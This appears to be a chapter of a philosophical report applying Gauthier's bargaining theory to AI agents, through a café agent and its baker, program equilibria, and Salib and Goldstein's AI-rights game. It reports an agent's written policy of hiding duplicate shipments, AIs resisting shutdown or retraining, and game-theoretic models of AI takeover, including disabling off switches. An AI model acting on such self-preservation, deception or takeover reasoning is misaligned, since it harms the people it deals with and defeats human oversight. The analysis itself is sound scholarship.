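### When constraint pays

People can often tell something about one another's dispositions, but they also make mistakes. Gauthier calls such agents translucent, meaning between transparent and opaque, and gives a second argument that applies to them.

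Payoffs are scaled so that an agent who exploits a partner gets 1 and the exploited partner gets 0. Each agent gets c from mutual cooperation and n from non-cooperation, where c is greater than n. A share r of the population is constrained. When two constrained agents meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise each gets n. When a constrained agent meets a straightforward one, the straightforward agent exploits it with probability q, and otherwise each gets n.

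A constrained agent then expects

r[pc + (1 − p)n] + (1 − r)(1 − q)n = n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A straightforward agent expects

r[q + (1 − q)n] + (1 − r)n = n + rq(1 − n).

The first is greater than the second when

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(c − n)).

The left side compares how often constrained agents find one another with how often they fall victim to cheats. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects constrained agents' losses to cheats and grows as constrained agents become rarer.

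The threshold is 2 + 1 = 3 when n = 1/3, c = 2/3 and half the population is constrained. If constrained agents recognize each other 90% of the time, they therefore benefit from constraint only if cheats exploit them in fewer than 30% of their meetings. If only one agent in ten is constrained, the threshold rises to 11 and the limit on exploitation falls to about 8%. If nine in ten are constrained, the threshold is about 2.1.

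Critics have objected that the formula treats r as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the reasoning suits only a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, not a group of rational agents all choosing at once. Mintoff finds it inconsistent to assume that agents respond to one another when they choose whether to cooperate but take everyone else's disposition as given when they choose their own.

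The assumption is sometimes realistic for software. A developer who releases one purchasing agent into a market with thousands of existing ones can take their programs as given. But if every developer keeps redesigning, the share of constrained agents will change. With p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and the same payoffs, constraint has the higher expected payoff when more than about 29% of agents are constrained. Developers who copy whatever works will therefore make constraint more common above that threshold and rarer below it. The same incentives can thus lead to a market in which every agent keeps its agreements or one in which none does, depending on the initial share of constrained agents.

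A logical gap remains even when everyone is transparent. Suppose two constrained maximisers meet, and each will cooperate if it expects the other to. Each can know this about the other and still not know what the other will do. As Mintoff puts it, each may be waiting for the other to make the first move. Defining a constrained maximiser as one that cooperates with other constrained maximisers would solve the problem, but the definition would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for some other feature, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second.

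### Agents that read each other's code

Humans judge dispositions from faces, gossip and past behavior. An artificial agent could in principle show others the program that will make its decision, which would raise p and lower q at once.

In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson (1992) builds moral robots, as computer programs, that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. He sides with Gauthier but wants principles that agents can communicate, test and copy. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Artificial Morality*, notes that early writers like Danielson expected ethics to achieve results that are impossible under game theory, such as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and that later writers expected less.

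Such cooperation becomes possible when each player, instead of choosing a move, submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If the café and the baker both submit this program, each gets 3. If either switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of arrangement a program equilibrium.

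But with this instruction, one extra space in the text is enough to make two equally cooperative programs defect against each other. A more flexible program would look for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs can avoid the earlier problem of waiting for each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

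The programs can prove from each other's code that if the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so with enough time to search, both programs find the proof and cooperate. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists (provided the system proves only truths), so the flexible program defects too.

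Neither kind of program guarantees fair terms. Suppose the café submits a program that cheats half the time if the baker's program always cooperates, and cheats every time if it doesn't. The baker averages 1.5 by accepting these terms and gets at most 1 by refusing. Repetition could sustain the same lopsided terms.

In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) tries to use program equilibria to model something more like morality. He studies "Kantian" agents, which choose the action that would be best if everyone chose it, and so cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But some games have several such actions, and agents that pick different ones can end up with the worst possible result. Istrate extends the idea to some games in which the agents should take different actions, but he doubts that a general version would be of practical use.

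### Whether learned systems are readable

The proofs above are about programs written as explicit rules. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and inspecting them does not generally reveal how it will treat a new partner. It is easy to check that two models are exact copies, but copies can behave differently if their prompts differ. In the experiments by Akata and colleagues, changing the prompt made GPT-4 more forgiving. A supplier would also have to see the agent's instructions and memory, which businesses have good reasons to keep private during a negotiation.

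Some dispositions are easier to read because they are written down. A supplier in the Andon Labs tests who had seen Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments could have refused to deal with it. Even when an agent publishes its policy, others need to know that the agent follows that policy and will not change it after the deal.

Repeated testing can estimate p and q where proof is not feasible. But the estimates may become outdated, because q rises as an agent gets better at disguise. If p stays at 0.9 while q goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the ratio p/q falls from 4.5 to 2.25. This is below the threshold of 3 in the example, so constraint is no longer advantageous.

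The baker is in a worse position than another machine because she can't read code, and the agent may know far more about her than she knows about it. Software might therefore satisfy Gauthier's condition when it deals with other software but fail it when it deals with people, which is the case this report is about.

### Agreements that nobody made

Under Gauthier's theory, an agent should follow terms that it would have accepted in a bargain that never took place. But suppose a dairy would have been willing to pay the café 1,000 euros for a promise to buy the dairy's overpriced oat milk all year, and it would have made sense for the agent to accept. The dairy never made the offer, so the agent has no reason to buy the oat milk now. If a merely possible agreement doesn't bind the agent here, Gauthier has to explain why his imagined bargain does.

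Gauthier later replied that people cannot hold a bargaining session to settle the terms of their society, but that living by the terms they would have reached brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This may appeal to someone who already values voluntary association, but the Foole does not, and the argument was supposed to persuade him whatever he wanted.

A more practical defense is that agents who act as if they had already bargained avoid the delay and conflict of real bargaining. This gives a selfish agent a reason to comply, provided its partners also comply and have the same terms in mind. But its reason then comes from what its actual partners do, and the imagined bargain only helps everyone settle on the same terms.

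A related doubt is whether it is rational to keep an actual promise after the other party has done their part. Gauthier argues that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He reasons that people can gain from agreements only if they can expect one another to keep them, so if it is rational to make an agreement, it is also rational to keep it. A critic can answer that once the baker has delivered, the agent already has everything it wanted from being trustworthy, and paying her is only a cost.

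The dispute is partly about the word "rational". An agent that is programmed to pay and can't change its program will pay whether or not philosophers call that rational. If the agent can rewrite itself after delivery but before payment, the critic's point matters in practice, because by the time payment is due the agent might no longer have the disposition its partners inspected.

### Prudence in place of concern

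Suppose the agent cheats the baker and nobody finds out. On Gauthier's account, the agent has made a mistake about how to pursue its own goals. The baker's loss matters only because it explains why she, and others like her, would refuse to deal with an agent disposed to cheat. That seems the wrong kind of reason not to cheat her, much like the bribe in Scanlon's dilemma. Gauthier's account also gives standing to anything that can strike a useful bargain. A purchasing program with no feelings would have the same claim on the agent as the baker if it had as much to offer.

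Gauthier has a fair answer to part of this. His argument is meant to apply to agents whatever they care about, so he can't start by assuming that they care about the baker. Once an agent is a constrained maximiser, it no longer calculates whether each honest act will benefit it. Mintoff describes it as disposed, in certain situations, to keep agreements for their own sake. It would even pass both earlier tests with the retiring baker, because it would point out her mistake and would keep the money if she released it from the debt.

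The same problem arises when an agent chooses a disposition. Mintoff notes that the argument compares only constrained and straightforward maximisation, so it succeeds only if every other disposition is worse. But some look better for a selfish agent. One is to keep agreements only with partners who can detect cheats. Another is to exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally, since such a partner never withdraws. If the baker can't tell one kind of software from another, the agent gains nothing by having a disposition that protects her.

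Gauthier also hoped that people who benefit from cooperating would come to care about their partners, particularly in activities that are valuable because they are shared, such as playing in an orchestra. This is a plausible claim about human psychology, but nothing in bargaining theory implies that an artificial purchasing agent would develop the same attachments.

In 1979 he concluded that the argument justified only distributive justice, the fair sharing of what cooperation produces. He saw no similar way to justify the rest of traditional morality, including some principles that he thought people were unwilling to give up.

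### Threats and the starting point

If the terms of a bargain depend on what happens without one, each party has a reason to make the alternative worse for the other. Suppose the agent and the baker can now divide the 100 euros however they like. With no threats, Gauthier's rule gives them 50 each. Then the agent announces that it will file complaints if they don't reach a deal, which would cost her 40 euros a week and the café 10 in staff time. The disagreement point moves from zero for both to minus 10 for the café and minus 40 for her. The same rule now gives the café 65 and the baker 35, without the agent having to file a complaint.

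Gauthier gives two reasons why rational agents would ignore such threats. One is that the threatening agent would not carry out its threat, because filing the complaints would cost it money and gain it nothing. This fits badly with the rest of his theory, which relies on agents being able to commit themselves to acts that will later be against their interests. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can presumably bind itself to carry out a threat. If agents can read each other's programs, they can see both kinds of commitment.

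His other reason is that threats are wasteful, so rational agents would prefer a world in which nobody makes them. That may be true of parties who can hurt each other equally. But in the example, the café gains 15 euros from its threat and would give this up only if it thought the threat might fail or someone else might threaten it.

To keep coercion out of the starting point, Gauthier adds the Lockean proviso, which forbids an agent to better its own position by worsening someone else's, compared with how each would have fared without the other. This returns the disagreement point to zero. In 1979 he adopted something like the proviso but admitted that his argument had not established it. He later tried to derive it from rational choice, arguing that agents would refuse to cooperate with anyone who violated it. If a baker will never accept a deal made under threat, the agent has no reason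 to threaten her. But the agent could equally commit itself to rejecting any deal that ignores its threat, and rationality alone does not determine which of them will back down.

Uzan-Milofsky thinks the difficulty affects the whole theory. She argues that Gauthier's bargainers seek mutual advantage from the start, so they already accept the impartial limits that the bargain is supposed to produce. She reports that by 1993 he had abandoned several key points of the 1986 version. He later decided that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model and turned to assurance games, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do so.

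### Building agents to look for agreement

Some researchers want to use bargaining theory to design AI systems. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should try to do what the people affected by its actions would agree to. They define an agreement as an arrangement that each party freely joins because it beats that party's best alternative, and that involves no deception, manipulation or coercion.

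Working out what everyone would agree to takes time and computing power, so the system should often use something cheaper. In familiar cases it can follow a rule, and in unusual or important ones it can simulate a negotiation or ask the people concerned. One way to formalize this is to pick the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method).

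Nash's measure of an agreement is the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without one. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile when the improvement in the outcome is likely to outweigh the extra computation.

Suppose it starts to rain on flour that the baker has left outside the café, and nobody can reach her. An agent following a rule against touching other people's property would leave the flour alone, while one that simulated a negotiation would bring the sacks inside, because she would almost certainly want that.

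Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide what to do. In half of them, the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to reason from rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated bargaining scored nearly perfectly on both but used the most text. Models told to choose a method case by case fell in between, and the smallest model seemed to benefit most from that instruction. Without guidance on how to reason, the models used very little text and were reasonably accurate, though noticeably less so on the hard cases. The scores partly reflect how the test was made, because the researchers wrote the answer key themselves and based it on what a simulated bargain would recommend.

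Here the imagined agreement is evidence of what the baker wants, which makes it less puzzling than one that is supposed to bind a selfish agent. An agent can still misjudge what the baker wants, so a system that breaks rules because it predicts consent needs a way to detect those mistakes.

Gauthier's agents bargain for themselves and accept limits because they gain by doing so. The system that Levine and colleagues describe instead works out a fair bargain among other people, and it acts on the result because its designers built it to. Levine and colleagues also exclude coercion by definition, whereas Gauthier tried to show that rational agents would reject it. A café owner could buy a purchasing agent built like this system, or one instructed to make as much money as it can, and the two could be equally good at bargaining.

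## Bargaining when one side is far stronger

The café's agent has to offer the baker terms she will accept, because it needs bread and has no better way to get it. If it could bake for itself at half her price, or steal the bread from her van every morning without risk, neither repeated dealings nor the prospect of agreement would give it a reason to treat her fairly. Both arguments apply only when each side has something to gain from the other and neither can take what it wants.

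### Rough equality

The assumption goes back at least to Plato. In the *Republic*, Glaucon challenges Socrates with what he calls the common view of morality, which Moehler treats as an early contract theory in *Contractarianism*. On this view, people most want to exploit others and get away with it, and least want to be exploited without being able to retaliate. Since few are strong enough to dominate everyone else, people settle for rules that forbid exploitation. Glaucon then imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible. He thinks anyone who owned one would steal and kill as he pleased, however moral he had seemed before.

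Hobbes held that people are roughly equal by nature, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. Since this means nobody is safe, everyone has something to gain from peace. Moehler points out that contractarians rely on this rough equality, whereas contractualists such as Scanlon do not.

David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) describes several conditions under which rules of justice are useful, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. Rules of property have no point when there is plenty of everything, and they lapse in a famine or a shipwreck. Hume also imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat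 these creatures gently, but that people would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and that the creatures could own nothing their masters wanted.

Hume believed that humans stand in this position toward animals. He added that Europeans, because of their great superiority over Native Americans, had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position toward them and to drop the restraints of justice and even of humanity. So merely believing that the weaker side cannot retaliate can lead the stronger side to do great harm.

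Humans would be the weaker species next to a sufficiently powerful machine. Risse observes that other creatures have never stood in humans' way for long, and that the best they could hope for was life as pets, livestock or zoo animals. People control animals by creating environments in which they play a subordinate role, and he thinks people might be unable to do this with AI. The gentle treatment Hume describes would then depend on whether the machine had anything like human sympathy, which skill at bargaining does not supply.

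### Dividing 100 units

Weakness can cost humans a good deal even while both sides still want a bargain. Suppose that a machine and a group of humans can produce 100 units of something by working together, and can divide the units however they like. If each side simply wants as many units as possible, Nash's solution gives each its disagreement point plus half of the remaining surplus. Where *m* and *h* are what the machine and the humans would have without a deal,

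machine's share = m + (100 − m − h)/2.

| Machine without a deal | Humans without a deal | Surplus from a deal | Machine's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 5 | 35 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the machine can get 60 alone, it has no reason to accept an even split, which would leave it 10 worse off. Gauthier's rule gives the same 77.5 and 22.5, since each side could gain at most 35 from a deal. If the machine can get all 100 alone, there is nothing left to bargain over.

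The humans' share can fall even if they can still do as much for themselves as before. If they could still get 20 alone, but what the machine could get alone rose from 20 to 60, their share would drop from 50 to 30. But a stronger machine may also increase what the two sides can produce together. If the total were 200, and the machine could get 120 alone and the humans 20, the humans would get 50 again and the machine 150. Inequality alone doesn't ruin the weaker side, as long as the stronger side still gains enough from the weaker side's help.

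### Gains from force

A party's disagreement point can reflect what it produces by itself or what it can seize. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a conflict between humans and AIs over resources, in which war would destroy 20% of the total and each side would be equally likely to win. For every 100 units, each side can expect 40 from war on average, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40. Nash's solution would give each side 50.

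Now suppose the machine has a 90% chance of winning. War is worth 72 to the machine and 8 to the humans, so the peaceful division becomes 82 and 18. If the machine is certain to win, war is worth 80 and 0, and the division is 90 and 10. The humans' 10 units are half of what the war would destroy, so if the machine's weapons destroyed only 2 units, the humans would get 1.

A machine that could produce 80 units by honest work would end up with 90, just like one that could take 80 by force, because the calculation doesn't depend on how each side would get its disagreement point, the amount it would have without a deal. Gauthier meant his Lockean proviso to exclude gains from force, arguing that agents would refuse to cooperate with anyone who violated it. But if the humans refuse their 10 units and the machine attacks, they end up with nothing, while the machine still gets 80. Their refusal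 matters less to the machine as it loses less by fighting.

Salib and Goldstein infer that humans don't need to be able to win a war, as long as they can do serious damage to an attacker. They suggest investing in an off switch that works some of the time, or in a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. In the example, raising the damage from 2 units to 20 raises the humans' share from 1 to 10. Such a system could be worth building, although a machine might try to disable it first. It would protect humans the way a nuclear arsenal protects a country, and the machine wouldn't need moral norms to be deterred.

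### People who have nothing to offer

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier accepts that his theory, which bases morality on mutual benefit, leaves out animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities.

Critics think this shows that the theory isn't about morality. Suppose the baker's father, who has dementia, wanders into the café and leaves an envelope of cash on a table. He has nothing to sell and will not remember the money. If the baker would stop deliveries on finding out that the agent had kept it, the agent has a reason to return it. If the father had no family, a selfish agent would have no such reason. Yet most people would think his helplessness makes it worse to take his money. A theory that gives people less protection the more helpless they are looks more like an account of truces between people who could hurt one another than an account of morality.

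A defender can reply that many people do care about such a man, and that the theory allows them to help him. Moehler argues that purely instrumental morality applies only where people have conflicting moral outlooks, or none, but all still want lasting peaceful cooperation.

This makes the theory more modest, and it may well be right about why rivals keep the peace. But a machine that could easily dominate humans might not share their goal of peaceful cooperation, so the reply leaves humans in the same position as Hume's creatures.

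### What humans could still sell

Humans could still have something to offer machines that were better than them at everything. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others by doing it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a tax attorney who bills 1,000 dollars an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose 500 dollars in fees. An accountant needs a full hour but charges only 300 dollars, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better with robots.

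The attorney hires help because her time is limited, whereas software can copy itself. But copies need chips and electricity, so Salib and Goldstein think the outcome depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need specialised AI chips to survive, so if chips are scarce, the AI can hire people and save its chips for more valuable work. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it just by staying alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that in this case the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

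Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than having no dealings, but not that it is better than conquest. The attorney doesn't consider seizing the accountant's house and making her work for nothing, because the law forbids it. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on, because a machine might gain from hiring them only at lower rates.

Sceptics often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replies in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that ants could do plenty of useful work for people, and that the main obstacle is that people can't communicate with them. Machines and humans can talk to each other, which removes that obstacle. But communication also makes it easier to give orders. People have generally chosen to own horses and dogs, which they can direct much better than ants.

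Machines also depend on human institutions. Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, works in premises that Andon Labs leased, and the business needs banks, courts and a power grid that people run. Even an agent far cleverer than any of its suppliers can still depend on its landlord. This dependence gives humans bargaining power as a group, though it protects the baker only if the landlord or a court takes her side. Humans would lose that power if machines could run or replace those institutions themselves. Salib and Goldstein note the same problem with trade in resources, which stops protecting people once the machines have bought what they want.

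### Legal rights for machines

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that humans could make peace more profitable by giving some AIs legal rights. They have in mind AIs that plan strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals. These AIs are too strong for humans to control reliably, but not strong enough to fight humans without risk.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the company's, the company gains by shutting it down or retraining it, and the AI can pursue those goals only by resisting. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can ignore the other or attack it by trying to disempower it permanently. In each pair of payoffs, the AI's is listed first.

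| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack, although both would do better in peace. The abstract of an earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* said that humans and AIs will be trapped in this dilemma by default, and the published article says that they likely will be. The softer wording is better supported because, as the article acknowledges, other games could describe the situation, including an assurance game.

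An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right against shutdown. Suppose that humans then put the AI to work for their own ends instead of destroying it, which gives the AI 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 in a war, and the humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and the humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything the AI gains from it comes out of their share.

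Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court to enforce it, this trade has the same payoffs as the café's prisoner's dilemma. If a court makes a cheater pay damages, the reward for cheating falls from 5 to 2, so both sides deliver and get 3 each.

Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because there might be no court left to enforce it. The proposal relies on many small trades being worth more together than one attack. At 3 units each, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 units, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Each side then has a selfish reason to keep the other alive and trading.

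### How much peace would have to pay

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. If an agent discounts the future too heavily, no number of trades is enough, though Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just raise the number needed. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. With δ at 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, so attacking is better.

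At one trade a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 means valuing next year's trades at about 80% of this year's. The payoffs are only illustrative, and bigger or more frequent trades would make peace easier to sustain. But the risk of losing future trade has the same effect as impatience. In this example, an AI would do better to attack if it saw a one-in-four chance each year that a new government would cancel its rights and leave it with nothing.

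The game also ends when one side wins, as if the winner could earn nothing more. Suppose that an AI could earn 2 units a round alone after a victory. Each trade would then earn it only 1 unit more than a round alone, and peace would become the better choice only after more than 5,000 rounds, even without discounting. If the AI could earn 3 units a round alone, peace would never become the better choice. So the case for peace depends on how much more the AI could earn by trading with humans than by taking everything they own and working alone.

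Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their new game has two equilibria, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. Let V be the value of lasting trade to the AI and p the probability that humans will keep trading. Trading is better for the AI when

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

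The AI has to be about 91% sure that the humans will cooperate if trade is worth 5,100, but only about 17% sure if it is worth 10,000.

To build trust, Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans would be giving up profits they could have kept, which is good evidence that they mean to cooperate. But Salib and Goldstein also argue that an early grant is fairly safe because people would override the rights if AIs did something frightening. An AI could conclude from this that the rights would give it little protection in a crisis.

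Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that commerce discourages violence among people, but they are weaker evidence about a partner that could live without the other side and can copy itself.

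The article's footnotes describe a less encouraging case, in which inquisitors in Portugal targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants to extort money from them by threatening prosecution. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, who might be imprisoned before paying their debts. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show why AIs would need protection against injury as well as the right to trade. It also shows that being commercially useful may not protect a weaker group from a stronger one. Driving merchants away hurt Portugal, but this did not stop the inquisitors, who profited from the seizures.

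The proposal would have no effect on an AI that could defeat humans with almost no losses and had no use for human work. Salib and Goldstein accept this but think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. They also worry that an AI might use its earnings to become that powerful, so they would not give AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely. Yet in their model, an AI attacks whenever it expects to gain more from attacking than from trading. If humans had little left to sell, a far less powerful AI could attack.

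### Several machines

Treating all AIs as one player makes sense if they are copies that share the same goals and can coordinate. Salib and Goldstein argue that the first highly capable AIs might be like this. But AIs with different goals might restrain one another. Suppose two machines hold 45 units of power each, humans hold 10, and any alliance with more than half can impose its will. Neither machine can win alone, but either can win by allying with the other or with the humans, so the humans' 10 units are as useful to an ally as a machine's 45.

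This protection can disappear quickly. If one machine grows to 51 units, it no longer needs an ally. Even at 45 each, the machines could join forces and divide what the humans have. Russia, Prussia and Austria did something similar in the late eighteenth century, preserving the balance among themselves by partitioning Poland.

Risse left open whether humans would gain anything from a shared authority among superintelligent machines. They might if the authority banned all seizures of property, including property owned by humans, to keep the machines from fighting over it. But the authority could also prevent those fights by giving each machine its own territory and letting it treat the people there as it liked. Machines motivated only by fear of one another could accept either rule. A machine would prefer the first for the humans' sake only if it cared what happened to them.

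## Learning morality by living with others

Most people who care about others came to do so by growing up among people, depending on them and playing with them, rather than by striking a bargain. They had some sense of fairness before they could explain it. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that artificial agents could learn morality in much the same way.

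Railton wants agents that reliably notice ethically relevant features of a situation, such as whether someone will get hurt or whether a harm was an accident, and respond to them appropriately. In lectures at Oxford in 2022, he added that the response must not depend on authority or sanctions, or be merely a means to something else. An agent that told the baker about her missing 400 euros only to protect its own reputation would not meet this standard.

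### From default trust to ethical judgment

A newborn has no proof that her eyes and memory are reliable, and she couldn't test them without using them. She has to rely on them first, form expectations and correct the ones that turn out wrong. Railton calls this default trust. It is defeasible, meaning that bad experiences can overturn it. He compares it to cooperating in the first round of a game with an unknown partner. She has to trust people in the same way, because if she relied on nobody until they had proved reliable, she would never get the experience she needs to find out who is.

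She also has to predict what the people around her will do. By nine months, infants can work out someone's goal from their behavior. Later they learn that other people's desires, beliefs and knowledge can differ from their own. A child who assumed that everyone saw what she saw would keep making bad predictions, so she needs models of other people that aren't centered on herself. Railton compares this to the way rats map a maze as well as tracking their own place in it, so they can represent routes they have never run. Similarly, a child who watches how an adult treats other people can judge whether to trust him before she deals with him herself.

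These models also provide much of the information needed for moral judgment. Suppose the baker's assistant drops a tray of pastries. Whether he meant to matters for predicting what he will do next and for deciding whether to learn from him and whether to blame him. Railton says that infants begin to use clues about intention for all three purposes by the end of their first year. He also cites reviews of brain-imaging studies, which found that moral judgment uses the same network as memory, imagining the future and working out what others think, though he warns that it is too early for a definitive picture.

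The last part of the argument is that human intelligence is largely social. On this account, two-year-old children solve problems about as well as chimpanzees of the same age, but the children spontaneously work together on a task and share the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees do not. Language also depends on cooperation, because listening is worthwhile only if enough people speak sincerely. Good conversation requires people to let others contribute and to respond to their concerns, and these norms are close to those of fair dealing.

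If this is right, morality would be bound up with the abilities that an intelligent machine uses to learn and solve problems, rather than being a separate component that engineers could add and later remove. Removing it would damage those abilities too. Railton says cautiously that this could be true of artificial systems with high general intelligence.

### Children who help, share and refuse

Without encouragement or reward, children in their second year will try to help an adult stranger whose task has gone wrong. Toddlers who have completed a task with a new partner will share what they gained. At three or four, children in a range of cultures will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and may refuse to follow it. They give the harm or unfairness as their reason.

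Railton takes this as evidence that children learn morality partly on their own, and don't just absorb the rules around them. The refusals are good evidence that children don't simply obey whoever is in charge, but weaker evidence that they work out fairness for themselves, because a four-year-old has already heard adults and other children complain about unfairness many times.

He would like artificial agents to have some of this independence. A purely obedient agent would underpay the baker if the café's owner told it to. He accepts that highly capable agents are dangerous if they can question their goals, but thinks they are more dangerous if they can't.

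Railton says social learning also has a dark side. As infants learn more about social relations, they come to prefer what is familiar and later the people they see as members of their own group. He notes that researchers still disagree about the cause, and that shared activities can reduce bias. But an agent raised in a prejudiced society could pick up its prejudices. In one lecture, Railton imagines a benevolent superintelligence in 1970 that used all its resources to maximise well-being as people then understood it. At the time, psychiatrists regarded homosexuality as a mental disorder. Opinion improved later because gay people increasingly lived openly and others learned from knowing them. Whether an agent learned the same lesson could depend on which people it lived among.

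Railton bases his claim that losing morality damages intelligence on research into psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves little empathy or remorse. He reports that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, and struggle to stick to long-term plans. This suggests that the two kinds of deficit occur together in some people. It doesn't show that a lack of concern for others causes the poor planning, since one abnormality in brain development could cause both. An engineer might therefore be able to stop a machine from giving weight to other people's interests without impairing its ability to plan.

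### What students thought about runaway trolleys

Railton's other evidence comes from polls of his students at the University of Michigan. He asked them about imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers and the only way to save them leads to another person's death. He also asked how they would feel about a roommate who had saved the workers this way. The table gives the typical results he reports.

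| Case | How you would save the five | Should you do it? | Trust in a roommate who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley to a track where it kills one worker | About 80% say yes | Mostly unchanged |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge into its path | About 75% say no | 70–80% would trust them less |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which also draws another worker into the trolley's path | 70–90% say yes | Much as in Switch |
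| Beckon | Beckon to a large man so that he steps onto the track and stops the trolley | 60–70% say no | Much as in Footbridge |

Some psychologists think people judge Switch and Footbridge differently because they have an automatic horror of killing someone with their own physical force. Beckon counts against this explanation, because most students reject the action in that case even though nobody touches the victim. Railton suggests that the students imagine what kind of person would do such a thing and whether they could trust that person. If so, their moral judgments use the same models of other people that they use in everyday life.

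He describes the polls as only suggestive, since they were not controlled experiments. The students' moral judgments could also have shaped their answers about trust, rather than the reverse. Students who already thought it wrong to push the man would trust a roommate less for having done it.

In another poll, the students considered a rule that would make a self-driving car swerve into a wall, killing its one passenger, to avoid hitting five pedestrians. Over several years, approval rose from 35% to 65%. Railton tentatively suggests that the students at first thought of the car as something like a person, and later thought only about which general rule was best. This explanation could be a problem for his own proposal. A child learns partly from how people react to what her behavior reveals about her character, and an artificial agent may get fewer such reactions if people don't think it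 has a character.

### Agreements without feelings

Railton thinks an artificial agent could take part in a social contract without consciousness or emotions. It would need to foresee the results of its actions, assess the benefits and harms to itself and others, make commitments and regulate its behavior accordingly. Railton accepts that empathy, loyalty and guilt greatly help humans live by norms, but he doesn't think they are necessary for doing so.

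He compares artificial agents to corporations, governments and universities. These have no unified consciousness, yet they pursue goals, enter into contracts and hold themselves to norms. Their aims can differ from their members' aims, and outsiders often can't tell how they reached a decision. Societies have still developed ways of working with them, though he calls this a work in progress.

The comparison makes it plausible that something without feelings can make and keep an agreement. But corporations consist of people who can object to what they are asked to do, and an artificial agent may have nobody inside it who can object. In one of his lectures, Railton describes a college whose board members would all personally like to sell the college's shares in oil companies. The head refuses because selling would reduce the college's income. Railton uses the case to show that an institution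 can have interests of its own. The case also shows how an institution can keep doing something that everyone in charge of it regrets.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

The crucial step in the argument goes from modelling other people's interests to giving them weight. Suppose the café's agent knows that the baker is short of cash. Paying her a month late would earn the café 10 euros in interest and cost her 60 in overdraft charges. If the agent counts each euro she loses as *w* euros of its own, it values the delay at

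10 − 60*w*.

The agent will pay on time if *w* is more than one sixth and late if *w* is less, even though its estimate of the baker's costs is the same in both cases. A better model of the baker would make that estimate more accurate but would not change *w*. An agent with *w* at zero could even use the model against her, by working out how late it can pay before she complains.

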